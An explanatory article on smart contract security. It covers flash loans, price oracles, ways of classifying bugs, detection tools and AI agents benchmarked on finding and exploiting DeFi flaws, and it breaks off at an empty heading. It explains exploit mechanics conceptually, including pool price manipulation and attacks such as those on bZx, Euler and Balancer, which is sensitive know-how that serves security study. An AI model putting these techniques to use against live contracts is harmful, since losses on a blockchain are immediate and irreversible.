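# Does Success on Shallow Bugs Predict Success on Deep Logic Flaws? AI Agents and Smart Contract Security

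## Smart contracts, flash loans and price oracles

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain and check together, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Exchanges, lenders and similar services that run on smart contracts make up decentralised finance, or DeFi. A bug in a smart contract can let an attacker steal the assets it holds. AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task, can now find and exploit many of the simple, familiar bugs. It is much less clear how well that success predicts their performance on flaws that can be found only by considering several functions, contracts or economic assumptions together.

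The uncertainty comes partly from how people build tests. A simple bug is a convenient test case because it sits in one place, experts agree on what it is, and a grader can check an answer quickly. A flaw in how several contracts fit together takes much longer to reconstruct and grade. A test set can therefore consist mostly of simple bugs, and a high average score on it may be weak evidence of how well an agent handles more complex flaws.

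*Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 276 real attacks on the harder flaws, from October 2020 to March 2026. In each one, the attacker distorted a price or another economic quantity that a contract relied on. The victims lost $524 million in total, including $42 million in a single attack in July 2025.

Most stolen cryptocurrency is not taken this way, though. In October 2026 a thief took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which said the likely cause was a compromised developer laptop (Roberts, 2026, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*). The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* counted roughly $972 million in losses over the half-year, with the worst damage increasingly coming from stolen keys, infrastructure failures and configuration errors. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that two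 kinds of attack together fell from about 19% of DeFi losses in 2022 to under 1% in 2025: flash-loan attacks on price oracles (both explained below) and attacks that re-enter a contract before it has finished updating its records.

That last figure seems inconsistent with the $42 million case, which alone equals about 7% of the $611.3 million that Wu and colleagues give for all losses related to smart contracts in 2025. The two counts probably classify attacks differently, since Wu and colleagues include the corruption of any economic quantity, not just prices. Immunefi credits the decline to better defences, including stronger oracle design. Those defences were developed against human attackers, whose time is scarce, so past losses cannot show how well they would hold against agents that could work through thousands of contracts cheaply.

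### Programs that hold money

The Ethereum project's guide *Introduction to smart contracts* makes the usual comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine, where a buyer puts in the right amount and the item comes out without a clerk having to agree. Most smart contract activity began on Ethereum, a blockchain where a contract can hold cryptocurrency and release it under whatever conditions its author wrote, so it can do the work of a bank or an escrow agent. *Decentralized Finance*, Schär's 2021 survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put the assets in decentralized finance (DeFi) contracts at just over $10 billion. The tally on DefiLlama, a site that tracks these deposits, has since reached about $88 billion, though not all such sites count the same way.

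Anyone can inspect a deployed contract, its balances and its past transactions. Users can therefore check the rules before they deposit anything, and auditors, thieves and AI agents can all look for flaws without inside access. The code of a contract on Ethereum cannot change after its creation, so fixing a mistake generally means directing users to new code. When an attack succeeds, the loss is usually immediate and irreversible.

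People use a contract by sending it a transaction that specifies a function to run and its inputs. That function may call functions in other contracts, which may call others. The whole chain of calls succeeds or fails as a unit, so if the transaction fails, the ledger returns to its earlier state and the sender loses only the network fee. Ethereum also processes transactions one at a time, so nobody else can act between a transaction's first and last steps.

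Because any contract can call any other, developers build new services out of existing ones. Schär gives the example of a user who buys a dollar-linked token on an exchange, lends it out on a second service to earn interest, and places the interest-bearing token in a fund run by a third. Building this way saves a great deal of work, but it makes the fund's safety depend on the lender and the exchange, whose developers may never have heard of the fund.

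Lending contracts depend on accurate prices. A DeFi lender does not know who its borrowers are and cannot pursue them, so it normally requires collateral. The borrower locks up assets worth more than the loan and gets them back on repayment. MakerDAO, for example, issues Dai, a token with a target value of one dollar. In the version Schär describes, it required collateral worth at least 150% of the debt, so a user who locked up $100 of ether, Ethereum's own currency, could borrow at most 66.66 Dai. If the collateral later fell below 150% of the debt, the contract would start to sell it. Both rules require a current price for ether. If a lending contract uses a price that is too high, it can lend more than the collateral is worth, and the borrower then has no reason to repay.

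### How a pool sets its price

Prices in DeFi often come from automated exchanges. A conventional exchange matches buyers with sellers, whereas an automated one keeps a pool of two tokens and trades with all comers according to a formula. The most common formula is the constant-product rule,

x × y = k,

where x and y are the pool's reserves of the two tokens and k is a number that a trade must leave unchanged. A trader who adds some of one token may take out just enough of the other to keep the product at k. The price for a very small trade is then the ratio of the reserves, y/x. As one reserve runs down, each remaining unit of it gets more expensive, so traders can never quite empty the pool.

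Suppose a pool holds 1,000 of token A and 1,000,000 of token B. The product k is 1,000,000,000, and one A costs 1,000 B. A trader then adds 1,000,000 B, bringing the pool to 2,000,000 B. Ignoring fees, the pool must hold 500 A to keep k the same, so the trader receives the other 500. This single trade quadruples the quoted price of A to 2,000,000 divided by 500, or 4,000 B, even though A's value elsewhere has not changed.

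The price of A rises with the square of the pool's reserve of B, so doubling the B in the pool multiplies the price of A by four. In an example from *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026), a deposit equal to 10% of one reserve shifts the price by 21%, because 1.1 squared is 1.21. The effect depends on the size of the trade relative to the pool, so the same deposit in a pool ten times as deep would shift the price by only about 2%.

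Other traders normally correct such a distortion by buying the token where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which brings the pool's price back in line with the price elsewhere. But they can act only after the first transaction has ended, and until then any contract that reads the pool's price gets the distorted figure. Anyone with enough capital for a single transaction can therefore move the price that these contracts read.

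### Flash loans

Few people own enough to move the price in a large pool, but they can borrow it with a flash loan. This loan needs no collateral, and the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction is undone.

The all-or-nothing rule protects the lender. The borrower's contract receives the money, uses it and returns it with a fee in one chain of calls. If the money is missing at the end, the transaction fails and the ledger returns to its state before the loan, so the lender still has its funds. The lender doesn't need to know who the borrower is or what the money is for. Aave, a large DeFi lender, says in its documentation that these loans have no equivalent in the real world. Its fee starts at 0.05%, or $500 on a loan of a million dollars, and the holders of voting rights can change it.

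Flash loans have ordinary uses. A trader can use one to arbitrage a price difference between two exchanges without owning the money the trade requires. A liquidator can use one to pay off a failing loan, take its collateral at a discount, and repay the flash loan from the proceeds. In 2021, Schär called flash loans "highly experimental" but expected them to become an essential part of DeFi lending.

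Because of flash loans, contract designers can no longer count on an attacker's lack of money for much protection. An attacker who needs a million dollars to distort a price for a moment can borrow it, up to whatever the lending pools have available, and repay it before the network processes the next transaction.

### Price oracles

A price oracle is the source from which a contract gets an asset's price. Contracts need one because they cannot fetch data from outside the network themselves. Every computer on the network runs the same code and must get the same result, but a figure fetched from a website might change between one computer's request and the next. The Ethereum project's guide *Oracles* describes a hypothetical case in which one computer gets 3 and another gets 7 from the same contract, so the network can no longer agree on the state of the ledger.

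One solution is for outside parties to write the price onto the blockchain, where all the computers read the same number. The contract's users then have to rely on whoever supplies it. MakerDAO's oracles reduce that reliance by taking the median of prices from many reporters, so a single false or mistaken report has little effect.

A contract can also take its price from an exchange pool on the blockchain, which makes the pool its oracle. Most oracles now in use draw on outside data, and a smaller class relies on pools alone (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026, *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*). With a pool, nobody has to trust a reporter and anyone can verify the price. But as in the worked example, that price reflects the pool's reserves at that instant and may be far from the asset's price elsewhere.

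How serious this is depends on the depth of the pool. Müller and colleagues measure an oracle's strength by the smallest loss someone must take to distort its price by a given factor. For a constant-product pool, that loss is proportional to the reserves. They find that weighting each pool in proportion to its depth best protects an oracle that takes the median of several pools. If the oracle takes an average instead, those weights are best only against small distortions, and no single set of weights is best against large ones.

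A lending contract that takes its price from a shallow pool may be flawed even if every line of its code is correct. The pool follows its rule, and the lender correctly multiplies the collateral by the price. The mistake is to assume that the pool's price is the market price. A reviewer who checks each contract separately could miss it.

### Agents, benchmarks and forks

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The scaffold lets the model open files, run commands and see the results before it decides what to do next. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used three scaffolds: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, and OpenCode, which is open source. It found that the same model can score differently under different scaffolds, so a published result applies to the model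 and scaffold together.

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One benchmark, EVMbench, is named after the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the part of Ethereum that runs contract code. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 collections of code that were audited in contests on Code4rena, a platform where independent auditors compete to find flaws before a deadline. Depending on the task, agents must report the vulnerabilities, repair them or exploit them.

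The last of these would be a crime on the public blockchain, so researchers use a local test network or a fork, which is a private copy of a blockchain at a chosen past moment. Coins on a fork are worthless, and transactions there never reach the public chain. The same starting state and transactions always produce the same result, so an attack that works on the fork would have worked on the original at that moment, provided nobody else's transaction got in first. In one of their tests, Peng and colleagues gave each agent a fork from just before a real theft and counted an attempt as successful only if replaying the agent's transactions left the attacker with a net profit.

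Detection means identifying the flaw in a contract. In EVMbench, a second language model grades the agent's report by comparing it with a list of known vulnerabilities. Exploitation means carrying out a profitable attack in a simulated copy of the blockchain. The account balances afterwards show whether the attack made a profit.

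## What makes a bug shallow or deep

A lender that trusts a small pool's price may have no wrong line in its code, which is one reason to call its flaw deep. But people also call a bug deep because they have never seen one like it, because an attacker needs many steps to profit from it, or because nobody can spot it without understanding the market around the contract. The word "shallow" bundles four properties in the same way:

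- familiarity: the flaw has a form that security researchers already know;
- locality: a reader can see it in one place in the code;
- few steps: an attacker can exploit it in about one action;
- no economics: a reader can recognise it without reasoning about prices, incentives or accounts.

A bug can have some of these properties and lack the others. For example, one line in the token contract of Redacted Cartel, a DeFi project, used the wrong user's record to calculate a new allowance, the amount of an owner's money that another user may spend. The mistake was local, took very few steps to exploit and had nothing to do with prices. Yet *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it survived several rounds of auditing, including automated analysis, before an ethical hacker disclosed it and earned a $560,000 bounty. The line matched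 no known pattern of error, so a reader had to work out what the allowance record was for to see the mistake.

Flaws that need economic reasoning can still be familiar. On 20 July 2023 attackers robbed two token projects on BNB Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, about seven hours apart. Both projects used the same function, which overwrote the token balances of addresses that only looked random. One of those addresses could be an exchange pool, and overwriting the pool's balance wrecked its price. Someone had to know how pools set prices to understand the first theft, but could find the second target just by looking for the same function.

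*DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that copied code lets attackers repeat a theft before anyone repairs the copies. Its software compares the functions in a project with functions from past thefts. The researchers tested it on 17 pairs of incidents with the same underlying flaw, and it located the flaw in the later project in 14 of them. Because they chose the pairs for their shared flaw, the result shows that software can recognise a repeat, but not how often attacks repeat.

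In the same study, Cao and colleagues could pin 160 of 207 thefts on individual functions and needed a sequence of calls to describe the other 47. This is only a rough estimate of how common local flaws are. The sample leans towards them because the study dropped 17 incidents in which the faulty code lay outside the project's own source or was missing from it.

### Reentrancy, rounding and missing checks

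Reentrancy is the best-known bug in smart contracts, and an attacker used it against The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, in 2016. In its basic form, a contract pays out money before it updates its records. The recipient is another contract, whose code runs when the money arrives and calls the first contract again. Because the first contract's records haven't changed yet, it pays a second time. The whole mistake is visible in one function, and the usual fix is to update the records before paying.

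*Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic* (2026) lists three further forms of reentrancy. In cross-function reentrancy, the attacker comes back through a different function that uses the same records. Cross-contract reentrancy also involves a legitimate third contract, such as a token. In read-only reentrancy, the function the attacker calls mid-transaction changes nothing and only reports a figure, but that figure is briefly out of date and harms whoever relies on it. *SmartReco* (2024) explains that the manipulated and harmed functions belong to the same application in ordinary reentrancy, but to different applications in the read-only form. An auditor who reads only the victim's code may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

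Automated tools do worse when a bug involves more of the code. *Sereum* (2018) found that the academic tools of its day, which inspected code without running it, did not handle cross-function reentrancy accurately. A tool would have to check every external call against every function in the contract, which can produce too many combinations to check. *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) still describes good progress on single-function reentrancy and weaker results on the cross-function and read-only forms.

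A rounding error can be a simple flaw that takes an elaborate attack to exploit. Ethereum smart contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they have to round when they divide. Zhang and colleagues include loss of precision among the kinds of bug that tools could already detect in 2022. A single rounding error usually costs a negligible amount, but in the $128 million theft from the exchange Balancer, the attacker repeated small trades until the errors added up. A tool can easily find the division. Determining whether someone could make the loss grow is much harder, because it takes arithmetic over many trades and some knowledge of how the pool values its tokens.

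A bug's depth is a poor predictor of the damage it can do. A missing permission check, which leaves a function meant for the owner open to everyone, seems like the simplest kind of bug, but it is also among the most expensive. In the data that Cao and colleagues collected, 25 access-control incidents cost $1,085 million, while 20 flash-loan attacks cost $171 million.

Missing checks can also be hard to find. Nothing in the code marks where a check should be, so a reviewer has to know who is supposed to have access. Zhang and colleagues note that modern projects have owners, proposers, and lists of approved and banned users, while the tools they surveyed tested for much simpler violations. Wu and colleagues describe an attack on LUME, a token whose contract let anyone destroy other people's tokens, including those in an exchange pool. The missing check was local and of a familiar kind, but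 the pool's pricing formula made it profitable to exploit.

| Case | Form | Place in the code | Steps | Economic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy within one function | known | one function | few | none |
| Read-only reentrancy | known, less studied | two applications | several | often |
| Balancer's rounding error | known | one calculation | many | yes |
| LUME's missing check | known | one function | few | yes |
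| Redacted Cartel's allowance error | new | one line | few | none |
| The second BNB Chain theft | copied | one function | few | yes |

Depth therefore varies from bug to bug, even within a class. A price-oracle flaw is more likely than an overflow to need economic reasoning, but the class alone doesn't determine whether a bug is deep. An agent that scores well on "reentrancy" may have been tested only on the version in the first row.

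### Generic and business-logic flaws

Smart contract bugs are commonly divided by class. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-business logic vulnerabilities" for generic flaws, which come from the structure of the code and do not depend on what the contract is for. Its examples are reentrancy, integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it), weak access control and unprotected calls that hand control to other code. These flaws tend to follow recognisable patterns, so pattern-matching tools can detect them.

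Business-logic flaws come from the economic mechanism or workflow of a particular project. Examples include badly designed incentives, oracle manipulation, inadequate collateral checks, and changes to a contract's records that break the contract's rules. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to understand the intended financial model and how the contracts interact. Hu and colleagues consider pattern matching ineffective for finding these flaws.

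Cao and colleagues draw the line differently. They put access control under business logic, together with reentrancy, and their other category covers price and oracle manipulation. They intend the categories only for organising their library of past attacks. Still, two papers from the same year put access control on opposite sides of the line, so a claim that agents do well on "generic" flaws means little unless the reader knows which list of flaws it uses.

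Some of the results that Hu and colleagues report are also hard to place in their own division between generic and business-logic flaws. Their auditing agent, Heimdallr, found three previously unknown critical flaws in a DeFi project with more than $400 million in deposits, before the project released an upgrade. The three included cross-contract reentrancy, which is classed as generic. But a reviewer can find it only by following how the contracts interact, which is typical of business-logic flaws.

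Each bug is better classified by whether the code would be wrong in any contract or is wrong only because of what its particular contract is meant to do. The Redacted Cartel error is then a business-logic flaw, even though it occupies one line, and basic reentrancy is still generic. This test is based on what a reviewer must know to recognise the flaw. It doesn't show how far the flaw spreads through the code or how many steps the attack takes.

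### When a distorted price is only a symptom

Price manipulation, which looks like the clearest example of a deep class, also contains very different flaws. Wu and colleagues studied 276 attacks that are usually called price manipulation. In their view, the name describes what an observer sees during the attack and often doesn't identify the flaw in the contract.

They prefer the term economic-state manipulation. An economic state is any value or relation in a project that affects the economic result of an operation: a price, an exchange rate, a pool's reserves, or the link between shares and the assets behind them. A project is vulnerable if an attacker can bring about a case in which

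Commit ∧ ¬Φ ∧ Δ > ε.

Commit means that a sensitive operation, such as a loan, goes through. Φ is the condition that should have held for that operation, so ¬Φ means that the condition failed. Δ is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome the same operation would have had if the condition had held, and ε is the smallest difference that matters for that project. The definition does not require a false price.

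A theft in February 2026 illustrates the difference. The XDK token's contract had a housekeeping routine that removed XDK from an exchange pool without removing a matching share of the other token. Each removal made XDK scarcer in the pool, which raised its price, and the attacker eventually sold at the inflated price. The mistake was to let the token contract change the pool's holdings outside a trade or a proper withdrawal. The pool followed its formula throughout, and no oracle supplied a wrong figure.

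To sort cases by cause, Wu and colleagues added 91 flaws that auditors had reported in Code4rena contests, selected from 1,283 high-severity findings. Two researchers independently grouped all 367 cases, and a third settled disagreements. They sorted the cases into four categories, with eleven subcategories in total.

| Category | What the contract wrongly assumed | Real attacks | Audit findings |
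|---|---|---|---|
| Price-source trust | The price it reads is fair, current and properly checked | 93 | 39 |
| Protocol-internal accounting | Its own shares, valuations and rewards match the assets behind them | 54 | 31 |
| Pool and liquidity state | A pool's holdings change only through proper trades, deposits and withdrawals | 101 | 5 |
| Execution-time protection | The outcome has a limit, and every figure is up to date when used | 28 | 16 |

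The three subcategories of price-source trust are prices read directly from a pool, badly built or badly checked oracles, and fixed or outdated reference prices. The attack on EGD Finance exploited the simplest of these. Its reward contract took the token's price from a pool and paid out too much after an attacker moved that price.

Accounting flaws involve the rate between a project's shares and its assets, the value of combined positions, or the amounts owed to or by each user. Onyx, a lender, valued its deposit receipts by dividing the assets it held by the number of receipts. It assumed that assets could arrive only as deposits. When they arrived another way, the receipts became overvalued and an attacker could borrow too much against them, even if the prices of the underlying assets were accurate.

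The pool category covers tokens that can change a pool's balance (as in the XDK case), faulty links between a pool's shares and its contents, and unsafe handling of differences between recorded and actual balances. In one audit finding, a pool accepted all of an unbalanced deposit but issued shares only for the smaller side, so the excess went to earlier depositors. Execution-time flaws are trades without an effective limit on a bad outcome, and decisions based on figures the contract has not yet updated. For instance, the lender Kashi used an old exchange rate to check whether a borrower was solvent.

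By these counts, about two-thirds of the real attacks had a root cause other than trust in a price source. This supports the argument that price is often a symptom, although a different team might have sorted some cases differently. Still, the largest subcategory is a simple one, with 75 of the 276 attacks hitting contracts that read a price directly from the market. Such a flaw can sit in one short function and follow a pattern that auditors now know well. Finding it takes economic reasoning, but it may be shallow in the other respects.

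### Bugs that a fixed rule can find

A more practical definition would call a bug shallow if a fixed rule can find it. Researchers could then count shallow bugs by running a tool instead of judging each bug's depth. Two studies from before the spread of AI agents give examples of such counts.

Zhang and colleagues collected 516 bugs from 2021 and 2022. An ordinary outside user could exploit 385 of them, 341 from Code4rena contests and 44 from deployed contracts. The team listed the 17 kinds of bug that 37 existing tools and methods covered, and counted every bug of those kinds as detectable, as though each tool worked perfectly. Even so, 79.5% of the bugs in each group were undetectable. As a check, the team ran two of the tools, Slither and Oyente, and neither found any of the bugs classed as undetectable.

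They attribute the gap to the tools' rules, which were either simple enough to apply to any contract or written by hand for one project. A general rule for reentrancy can check for a chain of calls that returns to its starting point, but no comparable rule specifies what interest a particular lender should pay. Compound, a large DeFi lender, lost more than $80 million through a faulty yield calculation that nine rounds of auditing and a formal verification (a mathematical check of code against a written specification) had missed.

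*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five tools on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion. Only 32 of the attacks (25%) exploited a kind of flaw that at least one tool covered. The tools detected 11 attacks, about 9% of the total, which accounted for $149 million of the losses. The 25% is the share of attacks within the tools' scope, though Hu and colleagues cite it as the share detected. None of the tools covered the two most common causes, which were missing logic or sanity checks (42 attacks) and manipulation of on-chain oracles (29 attacks).

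The tools detected 11 of the 13 reentrancy attacks in the data and no others. They also covered access control at least in part, but found none of the five attacks in that group and none of the eight caused by functions that were wrongly open to outside callers. On this evidence, missing permission checks were not shallow bugs, and a rule that covers a class of bugs in principle may still miss every real example.

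Warnings also have to be reliable. Slither found all 11 of the detected attacks, but it raised 69 other reentrancy warnings on the same contracts. Chaliasos and colleagues did not verify those by hand, but they argue that most must be false alarms or unexploitable bugs, because thieves had strong reasons to attack those contracts. A rule that flagged every function would find every bug, so the definition is meaningful only if it limits false alarms.

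The definition also doesn't match what people find difficult. Code4rena's auditors work separately, so the number who report a bug is a rough measure of how hard it is to find. Zhang and colleagues found that 52% of the tool-detectable bugs and 54% of the others were reported by only one auditor. Developers may have run the tools before the contest and fixed the easy cases, leaving only the difficult ones of each kind. Still, among the bugs that reached the auditors, those within a tool's scope were almost exactly as hard to find as the rest. Price-oracle bugs were harder than average, with three-quarters reported by only one auditor, but there were only 16 of them.

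The result also depends on when someone runs the test. Zhang and colleagues thought that five of their seven categories of undetectable bugs had symptoms clear enough for researchers to write general checks. Price-oracle manipulation was one of these, and specialised detectors for it came later. If "deep" meant that fixed rules can't detect a bug, some of these bugs would have become shallow between 2022 and 2026 without any change to their code.

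Wu and colleagues compared seven of those specialised detectors. The most successful, SmartCat, identified 139 of the 276 attacks, or 50.4%. It analyses the attacker's contract, so it cannot detect an attack until the attacker has put that contract on the blockchain. GPTScan, which uses a language model to read the victim's source code, found 134 attacks but also raised false alarms on 54 of 441 reputable DeFi applications. Of the same 276 attacks, DeFiTainter found 96, PMDetector 87 and DeFiRanger 69. For DeFort and DeFiScope, the comparison relies on figures from their developers, who reported 50 and 76 detections on a smaller set of 95 attacks.

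GPTScan and PMDetector each failed to analyse 36 cases, mainly because the source code was not public. Most of the other misses occurred because the tools rely on what their designers specified in advance. DeFiRanger compares movements of money with a list of known trading patterns, and an attack that exploits miscounted shares may not contain such a trade. DeFort depends on abnormal prices and visible profits, so it can miss an attacker who takes the gain as inflated collateral. DeFiTainter follows data from a fixed list of starting points to a fixed list of sensitive operations, and the second list did not include the internal exchange rate that was the sensitive step in the MetaLend attack.

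Earlier evaluations could hide these gaps. In the six older attack collections that Wu and colleagues re-examined, between 48% and 81% of the cases came from two of the eleven subcategories, prices read directly from the market and tokens that can alter a pool's balance. A detector built for those two could score well on average while missing most of the others.

### Why agents may not share the limits of fixed rules

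GPTScan and PMDetector both use language models, but they seem to have missed these flaws because of steps that run before the model. GPTScan selects functions by their names and by keywords, then passes only those to the model. In an attack on a token sale called WSM, it extracted 13 functions from the contract, but the vulnerable one did not match the rule for price manipulation. No function reached the model, so the miss doesn't show what the model would have concluded. PMDetector similarly missed the LUME flaw because its preliminary analysis did not treat the change in balances as a sensitive operation.

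The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are also well behind those available in late 2026. Wu and colleagues recommend using the model earlier to help identify sensitive operations and infer the rules a project is supposed to obey.

An agent can follow a call into another contract, read comments and documentation for clues about the project's purpose, and revise its idea of the flaw if a test on a fork fails. None of this requires someone to have described the flaw beforehand.

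The study by Chaliasos and colleagues shows why knowing a contract's purpose matters. Besides fully automatic tools, they considered tools that check a contract against properties written by a person, such as a rule that withdrawals may never exceed deposits. They did not run these tools, but estimated that they could have prevented 47 of the 127 attacks, with losses of $1.1 billion. The tools already existed, but someone had to supply the properties. If an agent can infer the properties from the code and documents, it removes one of the main obstacles that limited fixed rules to simple bugs.

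Heimdallr provides some evidence that this can work. Hu and colleagues gave it the source code of 20 projects that had suffered large thefts after June 2025. In 17 cases, it identified the functions at fault and described the attackers' strategy. The agent groups related functions across files, considers what someone with almost unlimited borrowed money could do, and looks for separate weaknesses that combine into one attack. For Balancer's rounding error, the language model did the arithmetic poorly, and a conventional constraint solver (a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of conditions) showed that the error could grow. The result therefore came from a model combined with conventional tools, some of which are built on rules.

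The choice of model also made a large difference. On 30 projects from auditing contests, the same scaffold found 33% of the known flaws with the least successful model and 79% with the most successful. If the surrounding rules alone had limited performance, changing the model would not have changed the results that much.

The 17 successes may overstate how well the agent would detect a truly new flaw. Hu and colleagues argue that the models had not seen the thefts in training, given when they happened. But Heimdallr consults a library of past attack reports and can search the web for recent incidents, so it could have found the answers there regardless of when the models were trained. The test also required the agent only to detect flaws, not to produce a working attack. In the three cases the agent missed, the flaw depended on off-chain components or outside price sources that were absent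 from the code it received.

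## What flash-loan and oracle attacks required

The names "flash-loan attack" and "oracle attack" describe what an attacker used. They don't identify the flaw in the contract, so they don't indicate how hard it was to find.

A flash loan supplies money, but the contract must already have a weakness that money can exploit. "Flash loans are not the vulnerability," according to *Flash Loan Attacks*, a guide from Hacken, a company that sells security audits.

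"Oracle attack" covers at least two situations. Sometimes the price feed works as designed and reports a price that someone has distorted by trading. A reviewer needs to understand markets to foresee this. In other cases the feed itself is wrong. A developer may have misconfigured it, the contract may accept a report without properly checking who sent it, or someone may have broken into a server, which a reviewer couldn't see by reading the contract. An agent that is good at finding one kind of problem could be poor at finding the other.

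### How much the loan explains

Kou and Shen (2026), in *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost*, studied 901 reconstructions of past attacks from DeFiHackLabs, a community-maintained collection. Using the collection's labels, they counted 149 as price or oracle manipulation. Attackers funded 84.6% of those with a flash loan or a close equivalent, such as a pool that sends tokens before it receives payment. Because such funding is so common in price manipulation, knowing that an attacker used it does little to identify the flaw they found.

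Distorting a price is also cheaper than it looks. In 51% of the 149 cases, the attacker moved the price in a pool and later traded back through the same pool, which recovers nearly all of the first trade's cost, apart from fees. In the one case that Kou and Shen rebuilt trade by trade, the round trip cost less than half a percent of the capital. Attackers bore the full cost of moving the price in only 6.7% of cases.

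The label "price manipulation" was also applied loosely. Kou and Shen's study included a full reading of 47 of the less clear-cut cases, and in 25 of them the attacker never moved the price by trading. Most of those 25 attackers altered a pool's balances or a project's books directly, but three changed no price. Those three cases had the label only because of a keyword in the collection's categories. One person did all the reading, so the exact split could change when a second reader checks it.

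### Hall and Stieger's count

*Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, a 2023 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, estimated that thieves had taken at least $6.5 billion from DeFi and said flash loans were often at the centre of the theft. A later study puts their share at less than a fifth.

Tim Hall, a professor in the University of Winchester's policing and criminology department, and Remo Stieger, formerly of SyntiFi Risk Intelligence, published that study in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises it. Hall and Stieger scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and identified 254 successful attacks on DeFi between February 2020 and July 2024, which caused $6.568 billion in losses. Of these attacks, 72 involved flash loans and accounted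 for $1.211 billion, or 18.44% of the total losses.

They sorted the 72 attacks into 14 types, then grouped the types by whether the attack manipulates a price feed or exploits a flaw in the project's own logic. Logic exploits made up 28% of flash-loan losses from February 2020 to January 2022, and 55% from then until July 2024. Chowdhary takes this to mean that attackers moved from price feeds to harder targets, and that better feeds will no longer prevent most of the damage.

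That reading depends heavily on two attacks. The study includes one governance attack, in which someone takes over a project's voting, that cost $181 million. Its largest attack cost $197 million. These figures match the thefts from Beanstalk in April 2022 and Euler in March 2023, both in the second period. If Hall and Stieger counted both as logic exploits, the two thefts account for most of the rise from 28% to 55%. If the entire $1.211 billion had fallen in the second period, logic exploits would make up $666 million of it. Without the two attacks, that would drop to $288 million out of $833 million, or 35%, and the share would be even lower if the period's total were smaller. The first period may also have had outliers, which would complicate the comparison, but shares of losses are a fragile guide to what attackers usually do.

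More than 80% of the study's losses occurred on Ethereum. The study also stops in July 2024, so it misses the $8.4 million flash-loan attack on the exchange Bunni, which shut down in October 2025 because it could not afford to relaunch securely. *FlashShield* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites 135 reported flash-loan attacks by November 2025, nearly twice Hall and Stieger's number. The sixteen extra months would explain some of the difference, and a looser definition probably explains some of the rest.

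One reassuring result from the study is that flash-loan losses exceeded 0.5% of the value borrowed in only one six-month period, so nearly all of the borrowing was for something other than theft.

### Four attacks with borrowed money

Two attacks on the lender bZx in February 2020 brought flash loans to wide notice. The attackers gained about $350,000 and $635,000. Quantstamp's *Market Dynamics of the 1st bZx Hack* explains that the first attack exploited a logical bug but also needed market manipulation to succeed. The attack left bZx holding a loan worth more than its collateral. The lender had assumed that its own checks would prevent this, whatever happened to prices elsewhere. To see the danger, a reviewer had to connect a faulty check inside bZx with the thin market on an outside exchange where bZx traded, though either alone might have looked minor.

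In the second attack, bZx accepted collateral at a price that the attacker had just distorted. This makes it an oracle attack, a distinction lost when both thefts are called "flash-loan attacks". *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* used an optimiser on a local copy of the blockchain and found that both attackers could have made larger profits, of more than $829,500 and $1.1 million, by choosing better amounts. The hard part in 2020 was noticing that the two systems could interact.

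Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay at one dollar, lost $182 million in 2022. According to Chainscore Labs, a consultancy, an attacker used a flash loan to get a malicious proposal through the project's vote. Beanstalk had assumed that anyone with enough votes to control the project would have a lasting stake in it, and so would not vote to empty it. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to connect the voting rules, how quickly the project carried out decisions, and the existence of a lending market that let someone hold voting power briefly.

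The label "flash loan" fits better here than it usually does, because the weakness was that a borrower counted as an owner, not that a price was false. A project can fix this by counting only the votes people held at some earlier time, since someone who borrows tokens within a single transaction did not hold them then.

Euler, another lender, lost $197 million in March 2023. It let users donate their deposits to its reserves, and according to Chainlink's *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi*, the donation function failed to update users' debts properly. A borrower's deposits secure the borrower's debt, so a donation can leave the lender with a loan that nobody will repay. This risk is easy to miss because only the donor seems to lose money. A reviewer had to ask how a donation affects the donor's solvency, and the code needed to answer that question was elsewhere in the project. Chainlink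 sells price feeds and its article recommends them, but even a perfect feed would not have corrected Euler's record of who owed what.

In the fourth case, Balancer, an attacker needed many small trades to profit from a rounding error. Chan, Lam and Shipp, in *How Flash Loans Amplified a Rounding Error into a $100+ Million Loss*, date the disclosure to 3 November 2025 and trace the error to the exchange's older architecture, where many people had overlooked it. Balancer had in effect assumed that a loss too small to matter in one trade would not matter over many, and a reviewer had to do the arithmetic to see that this was wrong.

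Balancer also shows how much the published trends depend on how attacks are labelled. Chan and colleagues treat it as a flash-loan case, and its loss of over $100 million is at least 14% of the $680 million that Immunefi reports for all DeFi losses in 2025. Immunefi attributes under 1% of losses to flash-loan oracle attacks and reentrancy, so that figure must exclude Balancer, most likely because Immunefi counts it as a logic bug. CryptoSlate's *DeFi's old hack vectors are fading* reports that logic bugs caused 89.1% of the year's losses.

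### Three attacks through the price feed

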